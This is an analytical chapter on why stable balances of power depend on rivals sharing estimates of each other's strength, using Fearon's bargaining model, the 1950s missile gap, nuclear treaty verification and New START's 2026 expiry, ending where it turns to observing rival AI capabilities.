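# Observability of Capabilities as a Condition for Stable Balancing

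## Why balancing depends on shared estimates of power

A balance of power is an arrangement among rival states in which none is strong enough to dominate the others. No world government keeps the peace between them, a condition that scholars of international relations call anarchy, so each state looks after its own safety. States usually do this by balancing, which means building up their own strength or allying with others so that no rival can dominate them.

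To balance against its rivals, a government has to judge how strong they are. For the balance to keep the peace, the rivals also have to roughly agree on their relative strength. A state that thinks itself strong while its neighbours think it weak will make demands that they are unwilling to meet. Rivals have a shared estimate of power when their judgments of relative strength are close enough to bargain and plan on. How good that estimate can be depends on observability, meaning how accurately and how soon outsiders can learn the level, use and growth of a rival's capability.

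Artificial intelligence has made this old subject more urgent because AI power is harder to observe than the soldiers, ships and factories that governments have long counted. An AI system is largely software, which its owner can hide, copy or improve with little outward sign. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that rivals are likely to disagree about how AI affects the balance, and that two states might go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning. Their argument relies on a general claim from the study of war, that rivals who disagree about their relative strength are more likely to fight. That claim is partly right, but its exact form matters.

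### Building up and allying

Kenneth Waltz, who founded neorealism with *Theory of International Politics* (1979), distinguished two ways a state can balance against a rival. It can strengthen itself by investing in arms, industry or better strategy, or it can seek allies and try to draw away the rival's allies. Waltz thought the first was more dependable, partly because governments are less likely to misjudge their strength against a single rival than the strength and loyalty of a coalition.

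Alliances can make power hard to measure. *Following the Leader*, a book on how states copy one another's military pacts, describes a defence partnership that Colombia and Ecuador signed in 1864. The treaty specified the naval forces each would provide in a conflict, but neither country had a working navy, and Colombia had abolished its naval ministry almost forty years earlier. A rival relying on the treaty would have estimated their naval power quite differently from one who inspected their harbours.

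Some scholars doubt that balance keeps the peace. *The Purposes of Arms Control*, an essay on what governments want from arms treaties, describes the view that certain states are unusually prone to war and that peace depends on the more contented powers keeping a preponderance of military strength. Power transition theorists also regard near-equality as dangerous, because it gives a rising and dissatisfied state a real chance of overturning the existing order. This disagreement about which distribution of power is safe is serious, but it matters less for whether stability depends on shared estimates, since a preponderance deters only a challenger who recognises it.

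### What a balancer has to know

A balancing state needs to know how strong its rival is, how the rival is likely to use that strength, and how fast that strength is growing.

A state's level of power is hard to measure. The realist Hans Morgenthau divided national power into nine components, according to *The Balance of Power and War*, a textbook chapter on measuring power. Five are fairly tangible: geography, natural resources, industry, population and military readiness. The other four are national character, morale, the skill of a country's diplomats and the quality of its government. A foreign analyst can map the geography and count the people and steelworks, but nobody has a good way to measure morale. Morgenthau concluded that no state can be sure it has estimated power correctly, so a prudent state aims for superiority instead of equality to give itself a margin of safety. Two rivals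 who both reason this way cannot both succeed, and their efforts feed an arms race.

How a state is likely to use its power matters separately from its strength, because the same army is more or less alarming depending on what its government would fight for. A rival's growth matters because a state that waits until the rival is visibly stronger may respond too late. A simple bargaining model shows where each kind of ignorance causes problems.

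### When no deal is acceptable

The model comes from Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). Because war is costly, two states that could foresee its result would both do better to agree on that result beforehand. A good explanation of war therefore has to show why they fail to reach such an agreement, not only that they quarrel or that each hopes to gain by fighting.

Suppose states A and B dispute territory worth 100, which they can divide as they like. If they fight, the winner takes all of it and each side bears costs of 10. Suppose both think A has a 60% chance of winning. A then expects 60 from war, less 10 in costs, and will accept no settlement below 50. B expects 40 less 10, so it will insist on keeping at least 30 and will give A at most 70. Both prefer any split that gives A between 50 and 70 to war. The width of that range, 20, equals the two sides' combined costs.

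Now suppose each side makes its own estimate of A's chance of winning. If A puts it at 60% and B at 55%, A still demands at least 50 and B will give up at most 65, so both would accept any deal from 50 to 65. If A puts it at 75% and B at 45%, A demands at least 65 and B offers at most 55. No deal is acceptable to both, although both governments calculate sensibly and neither wants war for its own sake.

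In general, write V for the value of the prize, p_A for A's estimate of A's chance of winning, p_B for B's estimate of that same chance, and c_A and c_B for the costs of war. A deal exists when

p_A × V − c_A ≤ p_B × V + c_B,

which rearranges to

p_A − p_B ≤ (c_A + c_B) / V.

So the gap between the two estimates must not exceed the combined costs of war as a share of the prize. Besides the two cases above, the table includes a costlier war and Fearon's two examples, in which war costs each side 20.

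| Case | A's estimate of A's chance | B's estimate of A's chance | Cost to each | Least A accepts | Most B gives | Possible deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild disagreement | 60% | 55% | 10 | 50 | 65 | 50 to 65 |
| Strong disagreement | 75% | 45% | 10 | 65 | 55 | None |
| Strong disagreement, costlier war | 75% | 45% | 20 | 55 | 65 | 55 to 65 |
| Fearon: even match | 50% | 50% | 20 | 30 | 70 | 30 to 70 |
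| Fearon: both certain to win | 100% | 0% | 20 | 80 | 20 | None |

The historian Geoffrey Blainey had written two decades earlier that "wars usually begin when two nations disagree on their relative strength." Mutual optimism means that both sides expect to do well in a conflict, so neither accepts the other's terms. The formula makes Blainey's claim more exact but weaker, because optimism rules out every deal only when it exceeds the costs of fighting. In the first row of the table, A puts its chances at 60% and B puts its own at 45%, which add up to more than 100%, yet there is plenty of room for a settlement.

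Two governments can reach a settlement even if their shared estimate of power is wrong. For example, they can settle if both believe A has a 60% chance of winning a war when its true chance is 30%. But a shared mistake is a fragile basis for peace, because one side may discover the truth before the other, and their estimates would then differ.

The tolerable gap depends as much on the value of the prize as on the costs. If the prize is worth 400 and costs stay at 10 each, the gap falls from 20 percentage points to 5. The mild disagreement in the first row then leaves only one possible split, 230 to 170. Rendall and colleagues report that some people expect the first country to build artificial general intelligence, a system matching the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks, to have a chance of global dominance. Governments that believed this would see a larger prize, so they would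 have less room to disagree about who was ahead. The enormous cost of war between nuclear powers would give them more room.

The result depends on the assumptions that the prize is divisible, that leaders are not risk-seeking, and that the outcome of a war is random, with one true set of odds. Fearon considers these assumptions mild, which seems fair for most disputes because states can compensate each other or link one issue to another.

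### Why rivals do not simply compare notes

If disagreement about strength is so harmful, both sides could gain by sharing what they know. On a strict account of rationality, two governments with identical information should arrive at the same odds, so any difference between their estimates must come from private information. Fearon gives two reasons why they do not share it. A state that hopes for a better settlement will exaggerate its strength, so its rival discounts whatever it says. And a state with a real but hidden advantage may lose that advantage by revealing it.

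Before the war of 1904 between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders, like most European observers, believed they would almost certainly beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about a 50% chance of winning if it attacked at once. If "almost certainly" means 90%, the two estimates of Russia's chances were 40 points apart, and a deal would have been possible only if the combined costs of war were at least 40% of the stakes. Japan offered compromises over Korea and Manchuria through 1903, but the Tsar's government made no serious concessions because it was confident that a weaker Japan would have to settle for less.

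Japan's estimate was better informed because it had excellent intelligence on Russian forces in the region and knew how much a decade of reform had improved its own largely untested army. Only the British, recently allied with Japan, had a comparable view. Japan could not convey this to Russia, which had no reason to believe a boast, and a convincing explanation would have revealed the plan of attack. The example is persuasive, but Fearon admitted that the theory of why states conceal strength rather than exaggerate it had yet to be worked out. In some later models, more information can even raise the risk of war.

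It is also hard to explain how rational rivals could both be optimistic. In *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, Debs (2020) points to the moment in 1914 when Russia ordered general mobilisation, a step certain to bring on a European war. Both Russia's French allies and its German enemies celebrated. If a country attacks only when it has good news about its chances, its eagerness should make the other side less optimistic, which is hard to reconcile with both sides celebrating.

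Blainey explained these disagreements by arguing that leaders are often swayed by moods and evade reality. Fearon adds that war is complicated enough for competent analysts to reach different conclusions from the same facts. For a balancer, a 30-point gap between estimates rules out the same deals whether it comes from secrecy, vanity or confusion, but the remedy depends heavily on the cause. Better observation can overcome secrecy, but it helps much less when a government has the facts and misreads them.

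### Agreement about strength is not enough

Blainey's claim also fails in the other direction, because states that agree entirely on relative strength can still fight. One reason is uncertainty about likely use, which the model represents as uncertainty about how much a war would cost the other side relative to the value it places on the stakes. Suppose the stakes are worth 100, both governments accept that A has a 60% chance of winning, and A thinks war is equally likely to cost B 5 or 25. A can demand 65, which B will accept in either case, or 85, which B will accept only if its costs are high. Demanding 85 gives A an even chance of getting 85 or fighting a war worth 50 to it after costs, an average of 67.5. This is more than the certain 65, so A knowingly accepts a 50% chance of war.

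German leaders made a similar bet in July 1914. On 18 July the German foreign secretary predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" over the Austrian plan to crush Serbia. Three days later Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Fearon relates that such statements barely changed opinion in Berlin because German leaders knew Russia had reason to talk tough whatever its real intentions. They could not have learned whether Russia would fight by counting its divisions.

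Growth produces a different obstacle, the commitment problem, in which both sides see the balance clearly and expect it to shift. Suppose the prize is again worth 100 but arrives as income, with 10 paid this year and later payments worth 90 in today's terms. Costs stay at 10 each. Both governments agree that A has a 40% chance of winning now and will have a 70% chance from next year onward. If B fights now, it expects 60 less 10, or 50. If B waits, A can leave it only what it could get by fighting next year, which is 30 less 10, or 20 out of every 100. Even if A hands over this year's entire income to prevent an attack, B ends up with 10 plus a fifth of 90, or 28. B does better to attack now, and no exchange of information would change that.

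A could promise to stay generous after it grows strong, but B would be foolish to rely on that, since nobody can enforce the promise. Whether B keeps the peace depends on the size and speed of the shift. If A's chance rises only from 40% to 45%, waiting is worth 10 plus 45% of 90, or 50.5, and B keeps the peace. Fearon notes that a rising state may even want to give away some of the sources of its new strength, and he interprets the old European custom of compensating rivals for territorial gains this way.

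When states disagree about the present balance of power, better observation can restore a range of possible deals. When they agree that the balance is about to shift, accurate observation is part of the problem, and it helps only if it lets them verify a limit on growth. Historical cases usually combine the two problems. The historian A. J. P. Taylor argued that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, meant to forestall a rival's rise. This fits 1914 quite well, because German military planners feared a Russian rearmament programme due for completion around 1917. But the July crisis also involved mutual optimism and misread resolve, so it is poor evidence for any one of these causes alone.

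### Hidden allies

Secret alliances offer a cleaner test, because they change a state's strength without changing what its rival believes. Suppose A and B both put A's chance of winning a war at 55%, and A then signs a secret pact that raises its own estimate to 80%. The estimates now differ by 25 points, which is more than the combined costs of war if each side would lose 10 points by fighting, so no deal is acceptable to both. If A announced the pact and B believed it, both would put A's chance at 80%, and both would prefer any split giving A between 70% and 90% to war.

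*The logic of secret alliances* (2025) starts from the point that an alliance must be visible to deter, and explains why A might still keep one secret. It argues that a pact pools its members' strength but also reveals who sides with whom, so secrecy becomes attractive when revealing this would be unwelcome.

Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub used secret alliances to study mutual optimism in a 2016 article for *International Studies Quarterly*. As Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War* summarises the work, bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are stronger than its opponent expects, and Bas and Schub concluded that mutual optimism is both a plausible and a significant factor in conflict. This evidence comes closest to testing the premise that balancing depends on shared estimates of power, since it concerns what rivals failed to know about each other. However, states that expect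 trouble have more reason to look for secret partners, so part of any link between secrecy and conflict could exist because danger leads states to make secret alliances.

Estimates of how common secret alliances were differ widely. *Following the Leader* states that nearly all alliances before the First World War were secret and that hardly any have been since. Bas and Schub class only about a fifth as entirely secret. Definitions probably explain much of the difference, because a treaty could be public while some of its clauses were secret. By either estimate, governments before 1914 balanced for decades without constant war, even though they were unsure what their rivals had promised one another.

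### How well anyone can measure power

Governments estimate national power in secret, and political scientists have tried to do the same openly and with hindsight. Political scientists usually use the Composite Indicator of National Capability, which averages a country's share of the world total in six things: military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. It does not measure morale, leadership, skill or software. The capability ratio between two states is one state's score divided by the sum of both scores.

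Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the capability ratio was barely better than random guessing at predicting how militarised disputes turn out. They then trained machine-learning models on the same underlying data to produce a new score, which predicted outcomes better by an order of magnitude. The score is in effect the probability that one state would beat the other, which is what governments estimate in the bargaining model.

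The standard ratio's poor performance does not prove that nobody can judge relative power, or that no balance could ever have rested on shared estimates. The political scientist Erik Gartzke argued in *War Is in the Error Term* that if uncertainty is a necessary condition of war, researchers can learn to tell which states are likely to have a crisis, but will do little better than chance at predicting which crises become wars. Data on outcomes have a related problem, because when one side is plainly stronger, the weaker one usually gives way before anything happens that would be recorded. Recorded disputes therefore tend to be those in which strength was hard to judge.

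The success of the new score shows that the same public figures can give very different forecasts depending on how they are combined. Rivals who agree on every figure can therefore still disagree about how much power those figures represent. To share an estimate, they also need some common understanding of how men, steel and money lead to victory.

Studies have not settled whether equality or preponderance is safer. *The Balance of Power and War* analyzes data on pairs of countries from 1816 to 2014. It finds that the stronger country is more likely to start a confrontation, as balance-of-power theory predicts, but that confrontations are less likely between unequal countries, as power transition theory predicts. Both findings could be true if unequal pairs fight less often and the stronger side starts most of the fights that occur. In both analyses, the effect on the chance of conflict is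 negligible. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article on how strength fades with distance from home, still finds no consensus. None of these tests measures what leaders believed, which is the variable that matters in the bargaining model.

### How much precision balancing has needed

States have needed only rough estimates of each other's power. If a war's combined costs equal a fifth of the prize, the two governments' estimates of who will win can differ by up to 20 percentage points and still leave room for a settlement both would accept. The costlier the war, the more their estimates can differ. States have also used coarse units when writing balances into treaties. In the naval agreements between the world wars, Britain and the United States held Japan to six units of naval strength for every ten of their own. *The Purposes of Arms Control* treats this ratio as a bid for advantage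 as much as for stability. Negotiators could work with such a figure because battleships are hard to hide, though Germany and Japan both later cheated.

Only large errors seem to have mattered. In 1904 Russia wrongly believed that Japan was not a serious opponent, an error Japan did not share. For most crises there is no record of the odds leaders privately assigned, so the exact size at which an error becomes dangerous is unknown. Rivals seem to have needed to agree roughly on who was ahead and by how much, and to notice a change in that balance before it became large. An error both rivals share does less harm than a smaller one that only one of them makes, provided the smaller error is large enough to outweigh the costs of war.

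Rendall and colleagues doubt that AI will meet even this undemanding standard. AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", they write, although missiles were also hard to count at first. They call current assessments of AI capabilities imprecise and often inaccurate. They add that a state could enter a confrontation unaware that a rival's hackers had already compromised its systems, and so misjudge its own strength as well as the rival's. These are reasons to expect wide gaps between estimates, but nobody has yet measured those gaps.

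## How nuclear arsenals came to be counted

Nuclear missiles are now the usual example of weapons that rivals can count. In the late 1950s the United States could not count Soviet missiles at all, and its forecasts were too high by a factor of more than thirty. Over the next three decades the two superpowers developed a way to count each other's arsenals accurately enough to support arms limits. The method relied on missiles needing launchers that are large and slow to build. It worked much less well for the parts of a nuclear force that are small, mobile or internal.

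### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. That November, US intelligence agencies estimated that Moscow could have 500 ICBMs by the end of 1962, or a year earlier with a crash effort. The United States expected to have 65 in 1961. Americans called the predicted Soviet lead the missile gap.

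The figure of 500 had little evidence behind it. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird), a CIA collection on the episode, reprints a chapter in which the journalist Fred Kaplan traces the number to an earlier scare about bombers. Air Force analysts had predicted 500 long-range Soviet bombers, partly because they calculated that Moscow would need about that many to destroy its American targets. CIA economists then studied photographs of new bombers outside the Moscow factory that built them. They saw tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but none ending in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The factory was evidently building bombers in batches of five, not ten as the Air Force had assumed. After Sputnik, in Kaplan's account, the Air Force gave up the bomber forecast and applied the same number to missiles.

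Soviet leaders encouraged the mistake. In February 1959 the premier, Nikita Khrushchev, claimed publicly that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. Secrecy made this bluff hard to expose. Foreigners could not travel in most of the country, and American U-2 spy planes had photographed the missile test sites but few of the places where missiles might be deployed. As Day explains in *Of myths and missiles*, Air Force officers could always argue that the missiles were somewhere nobody had looked. To refute them, analysts had to rule out every possible site, which took far more photographs than finding a single missile would have.

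The table compares two sets of US estimates with the actual number of Soviet ICBM launchers. The first set, approved in February 1960, appears in the U.S. State Department's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*. The second, issued in September 1961 after satellites had begun to photograph the Soviet Union, appears in the department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*. The head of Air Force intelligence dissented both times.

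| Date | February 1960 estimate | Air Force dissent, 1960 | September 1961 estimate | Air Force dissent, 1961 | Actual launchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 35 | 35 | n/a | n/a | 4 |
| Mid-1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 10–25 (as of September) | about 50 | 4 |
| Mid-1962 | 250–350 | 385 | no figure | about 100 | 38 |
| Mid-1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 75–125 | about 250 | 91 |

The new satellites, code-named CORONA, accounted for most of the change in US estimates. The first fully successful one, in August 1960, returned more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. By summer 1961, photographs had shown that many suspected launch sites were not ICBM sites. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, had told them that spring that the missile gap was a hoax. The Soviet Union did have a working ICBM, but it was cumbersome. US analysts now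 concluded that Soviet leaders had therefore decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few and wait for a better model.

Photographs narrowed the disagreement among US agencies without ending it. In mid-1961 their estimates of how many ICBM launchers the Soviets had ranged from "a few" to 125, according to a memorandum published by the U.S. State Department. By September the range was 10 to about 50. Analysts then had good coverage of little more than half the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be, and the analysts' own upper figure of 25 allowed for launchers they had missed. Day dates the definitive proof to a satellite mission late in 1961. The Air Force, which wanted a large American missile force, gave the highest estimates, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest.

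In the bargaining model, an error of this kind does not by itself make war more likely. Washington thought the Soviet Union was stronger than Moscow knew it to be, which left plenty of room for a settlement, though on terms that favoured Moscow. The harm was that the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once, and Khrushchev made demands over Berlin backed by missiles he did not have. Bird and Bird note that the new estimate exposed his bluff just as the Berlin crisis was nearing its peak.

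Satellites let analysts count existing weapons but not foresee what Moscow would decide to build. Early forecasts had been too high. The September 1961 forecast for mid-1963 proved correct, but later forecasts in the 1960s were too low. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* attributes these low forecasts to analysts' failure to recognise how much Soviet leaders would sacrifice to match the American missile force. By October 1972 the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,527 ICBM launchers.

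### From a photograph to an agreed count

By then each side could count most of the other's launchers from space, and the two governments had begun to write treaties that relied on that ability. The treaties call a state's own satellites, radars and other remote sensors its national technical means. States use these sensors for monitoring, which means collecting evidence about what another state is doing. Verification means judging from that evidence whether the state is keeping its agreement.

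| Agreement | In force | What it limited |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972–1977 | Froze missile launchers, including about 1,054 American and 1,618 Soviet land-based ones |
| INF Treaty | 1988–2019 | Banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 1,600 missiles and bombers and 6,000 counted warheads on each side |
| New START | 2011–2026 | 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads, and 800 launchers and bombers whether deployed or not |

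Counting nuclear arsenals starts with photographs of launchers. An ICBM silo is a reinforced shaft tens of metres deep, and building one takes many months and leaves roads, spoil heaps and fences that a satellite can see. In 1961, analysts found that launch installations at Soviet test ranges closely resembled those in the field, which helped them tell missile bases from other construction. Satellites cannot see submarines hidden at sea, but they can see the hatches over their launch tubes when they return to known ports. SALT I protected this kind of observation by committing each side not to interfere with the other's national technical means, such as satellites, and not to conceal its forces deliberately.

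The next step is to count launchers, because a spare missile can be stored in any large shed but nobody can fire it without a launcher. US intelligence made missiles on launchers its main measure in its February 1960 estimate. The measure was imperfect, because analysts thought that Soviet crews could reload and fire a second salvo some hours after the first. SALT I still froze launchers, because each side could check the other's. Its text did not give the number of Soviet land-based launchers, and the figure of 1,618 was an American count.

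Satellites cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile, so negotiators adopted counting rules based on what outsiders could observe. Each side tracked the other's missile tests and could tell how many warheads a missile released in flight. SALT II, signed in 1979 but never ratified, counted every missile of a given type as carrying the largest number of warheads released in any test of that type. If a state tested a type with ten warheads but loaded only four on each of its 100 missiles of that type, they would count as 1,000 warheads rather than 400. The state cannot gain by secretly adding warheads up to the tested number, because they are already counted.

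Declarations came next. The Soviet Union first supplied official figures on its strategic forces during the SALT II talks, and the INF Treaty of 1987 required each side to list its missiles, launchers and sites. New START gave every missile and bomber a unique identifier. The two sides exchanged full data twice a year and notified each other when weapons moved or changed status, sending more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023. Declarations made the analysts' task much easier than it had been in 1960. They no longer had to prove that Siberia held no missiles, because a single missile photographed at an undeclared site would be evidence of a violation.

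The last step is to send inspectors to a sample of the declared sites. Soviet governments had for decades treated foreign inspection as a cover for spying, but they accepted it in the INF Treaty. Inspectors confirmed the destruction of 2,692 missiles. American teams were also stationed for thirteen years at the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk to check what came out, and Soviet teams did the same at a plant in Utah. START I added about a dozen kinds of inspection and restricted the encryption of signals from test missiles.

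New START allowed 18 inspections a year, up to ten at bases with deployed weapons and up to eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At an ICBM base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose a missile and counted its warheads, which the hosts could cover to hide their design. This check let the treaty count the warheads actually on each missile instead of assuming a fixed number for each type.

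A small sample can discourage cheating on a large scale. If a fraction f of a state's missiles carry more warheads than it declared, and inspectors examine n missiles at random, their chance of finding at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

Suppose inspectors spend all ten of their annual visits on missiles. If the state has overloaded a tenth of its missiles, the inspectors have a 65% chance of discovering this within one year and an 88% chance within two. If it has overloaded only one missile in a hundred, the chances are about 10% and 18%. The actual chances were somewhat lower because some visits went to bomber bases.

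### Where the count fell short

SALT I froze launchers just as both sides were learning to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. An American Minuteman III could carry three warheads, and the Poseidon missile on submarines typically carried about ten. Both countries therefore added thousands of warheads without breaking the freeze. Later treaties counted warheads, but for convenience some of their counting rules did not match the real numbers. New START counted each heavy bomber as one warhead, although an American B-52 can carry up to 20 nuclear cruise missiles.

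Mobile launchers caused a different problem, because analysts could miss one or count it twice. From 1985 the Soviet Union deployed the SS-25, a truck-mounted ICBM that could disperse into the forest. START I required the owner to keep these launchers in small designated areas, with no more than ten in each, except during limited periods of movement. The owner also had to display them in the open for the other side's satellites on request. Inspectors at the Votkinsk factory counted the missiles as they left.

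Accuracy is even harder to observe. A warhead's ability to destroy a hardened target such as a silo is roughly proportional to

Y^(2/3) / CEP²,

where Y is its explosive yield and CEP, the circular error probable, is the radius within which half of the warheads land. Halving the CEP has the same effect as making the warhead eight times as powerful. Two forces with identical numbers of launchers and warheads can therefore differ fourfold in their power to destroy the other side's silos. Analysts inferred accuracy from flight tests, and in the mid-1980s the CIA decided that it had overrated the accuracy of one of the main Soviet missiles, the SS-19.

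Negotiators mostly limited missile size instead, which was a poor substitute. SALT I allowed only small increases in silo dimensions, in the hope of keeping missiles small, but Soviet engineers fitted the much heavier SS-19 into rebuilt silos. A similar dispute arose over range in 2014, when the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that the INF Treaty banned. Russia denied it and later insisted that the missile's range was below 500 km. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, so the two countries had no agreed way to settle the question, and the United States withdrew in 2019.

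The treaties also left out stored warheads. A warhead can fit in a van, and proving that an object is one could expose its design. The United States keeps stored warheads that it could load onto existing missiles, and Russia has a larger stock of short-range nuclear weapons, which no treaty has covered. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, called the imbalance in short-range weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" in February 2026, as Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026).

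### The Soviet biological weapons programme

Outsiders could at least count nuclear launchers, but they had almost nothing to count for biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of its three depositary governments. The convention banned these weapons but set up no inspections. At about the same time, Moscow began a large secret expansion of its biological weapons programme, much of it run by Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. At its height the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

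In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. US intelligence suspected the plant but could not prove it, and some American scientists found the meat story plausible. In 1992 Russian President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. Two years later a team of American and Russian scientists published a map showing that most victims had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

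Satellites had photographed several of the programme's sites, but the pictures did not show what the sites were for. The equipment was indoors, and a fermenter that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines. The programme also did not depend on a large peacetime stockpile. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat manager who moved to the United States in 1992, said that one plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could produce 300 tonnes of anthrax agent within a year of an order to mobilise. Before that order, an inspector would have found the plant idle.

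Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme mainly from people who had worked in it, starting with Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989. Within months, analysts could check Penkovsky's reports on missiles against satellite photographs. They had no comparable check on Pasechnik's account until Alibek confirmed it three years later. British and American visits to Soviet institutes in 1991 did not settle the matter, and the hosts denied any offensive work. That December, a Soviet delegation that included Alibek toured American sites. Alibek saw no sign of a weapons programme, but later wrote that the Soviet military reported one anyway. Many Soviet officials had assumed for two decades that the United States was cheating too.

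### How good verification has to be

No treaty's monitoring could catch every violation, but US officials who defended SALT II in 1979 argued that it did not have to. They considered verification adequate if it would reveal any cheating large enough to affect the military balance in time for the United States to respond. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, applied much the same test to the INF Treaty, though Reagan's officials preferred the term "effective verification".

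The standard depends on time as much as on the quality of sensors. Suppose a state secretly adds r warheads a month, its rival needs D months to notice and another R months to respond, and S extra warheads would be enough to matter. Verification is adequate if

r × (D + R) < S.

If 300 extra warheads would matter, and detection and response take six months each, a state that adds 20 a month will have gained 240 by the time its rival has responded. A state that adds 50 a month will have gained 600, so the same satellites and inspectors would no longer be adequate. Adequate monitoring is also harder when arsenals are small, because 300 extra warheads matter far more to a rival with 200 than to one with 1,550.

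Monitoring met the standard in the case of the Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. US satellites spotted it in 1983, in a location the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 did not allow. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989, before the radar was finished, and later dismantled it. Monitoring clearly failed the same standard with the Soviet biological weapons programme, which expanded for more than fifteen years before outsiders grasped its size.

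Critics of the standard object that detection does not guarantee a response. In 1961 the strategist Fred Iklé asked what a democratic government would do after finding a violation, since it might prefer to dispute the evidence. In 1980 Washington challenged Moscow over the anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk, but the Soviet biological weapons programme continued. Deciding which violations are militarily significant is also a political judgment, and some American opponents of arms control in the 1980s thought that tolerating small violations invited larger ones. Both objections are fair, but they apply to treaties generally. The standard is roughly right for balancing, because rivals can tolerate errors in their estimates as long as they notice large changes in time.

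### Did satellites make conflict less likely?

If better observation supports peace, countries should fight less when either side has reconnaissance satellites. *Spying from Space* (Early and Gartzke, 2021) tested this with data from 1950 to 2010 on which states had such satellites and on militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Serious disputes were less likely when a potential attacker or its target had reconnaissance satellites.

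They favour the explanation that satellites make surprise attacks harder. In their summary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, they argue that this makes most invasions less likely to succeed and so has contributed to peace. They also expect the effects of technology to appear mainly in the bargains states reach, which would help explain why earlier researchers struggled to connect new technology with patterns of war.

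The result supports the idea that observation helps, but it is weaker evidence that shared estimates matter. Few countries had reconnaissance satellites for most of the period, and those that did were mostly rich, powerful and nuclear-armed. Their wealth, power or nuclear weapons might have kept them out of serious disputes. Governments also choose whether to buy satellites, so researchers cannot treat countries with and without them as randomly assigned groups. A satellite that reveals troops massing at a border can prevent a surprise attack even if the two sides disagree about who would win a long war. The study has data on which countries could observe their rivals but not on what their leaders believed about those rivals.

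### After New START

New START's inspections stopped long before the treaty expired. The two sides suspended them in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and they never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty but promised to respect its limits. The next month, a senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had stopped sharing information about its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*, 2023). Russia soon clarified that it would still give notice of ballistic missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

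Early in 2024 the US State Department reported that, because of this loss, it could not certify that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads. It believed that Russia might have exceeded the limit by a small number, but was confident that there had been no large breach. The United States could still use satellites to rule out a major build-up, but it could not count the warheads on individual missiles without inspections.

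New START expired on 5 February 2026. Vladimir Putin had proposed in September 2025 that both sides keep to its limits for another year. Donald Trump called this a good idea at first, but Liang reports that the United States never formally replied. On the day it expired, Trump said that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the two largest nuclear arsenals had no caps for the first time in more than half a century.

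Six days later the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. Neither side can easily check whether the other is doing so, because either could load stored warheads onto missiles already in their silos, with no new construction for satellites to photograph. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated New START, told a Senate committee that Russia could quickly pull ahead if Washington began adding warheads. The NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, warns that the loss of data exchanges and of the treaty's consultative commission encourages both sides to plan for the worst. American planners did so in the late 1950s, although satellites now make errors as large as the missile gap much less likely.

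China has never accepted limits on its arsenal or inspections of it. In 2021 independent researchers using commercial satellite pictures found some 230 missile silos under construction in its western deserts, and others soon turned up elsewhere. Anyone with access to the pictures could count the silos, but nobody outside China could be sure how many held missiles. Trump wanted China to join a new treaty, but Beijing said in February 2026 that it would not take part in disarmament negotiations at that stage.

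By late September there were still no negotiations to replace New START. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said they should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026). On 19 November the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals. Trump said China had offered to stop its build-up if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it would negotiate. The leaders set no timetable for the dialogue, as The Korea Times reported in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration'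 from unprecedented summit* (2026).

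## What outsiders can see of a rival's AI

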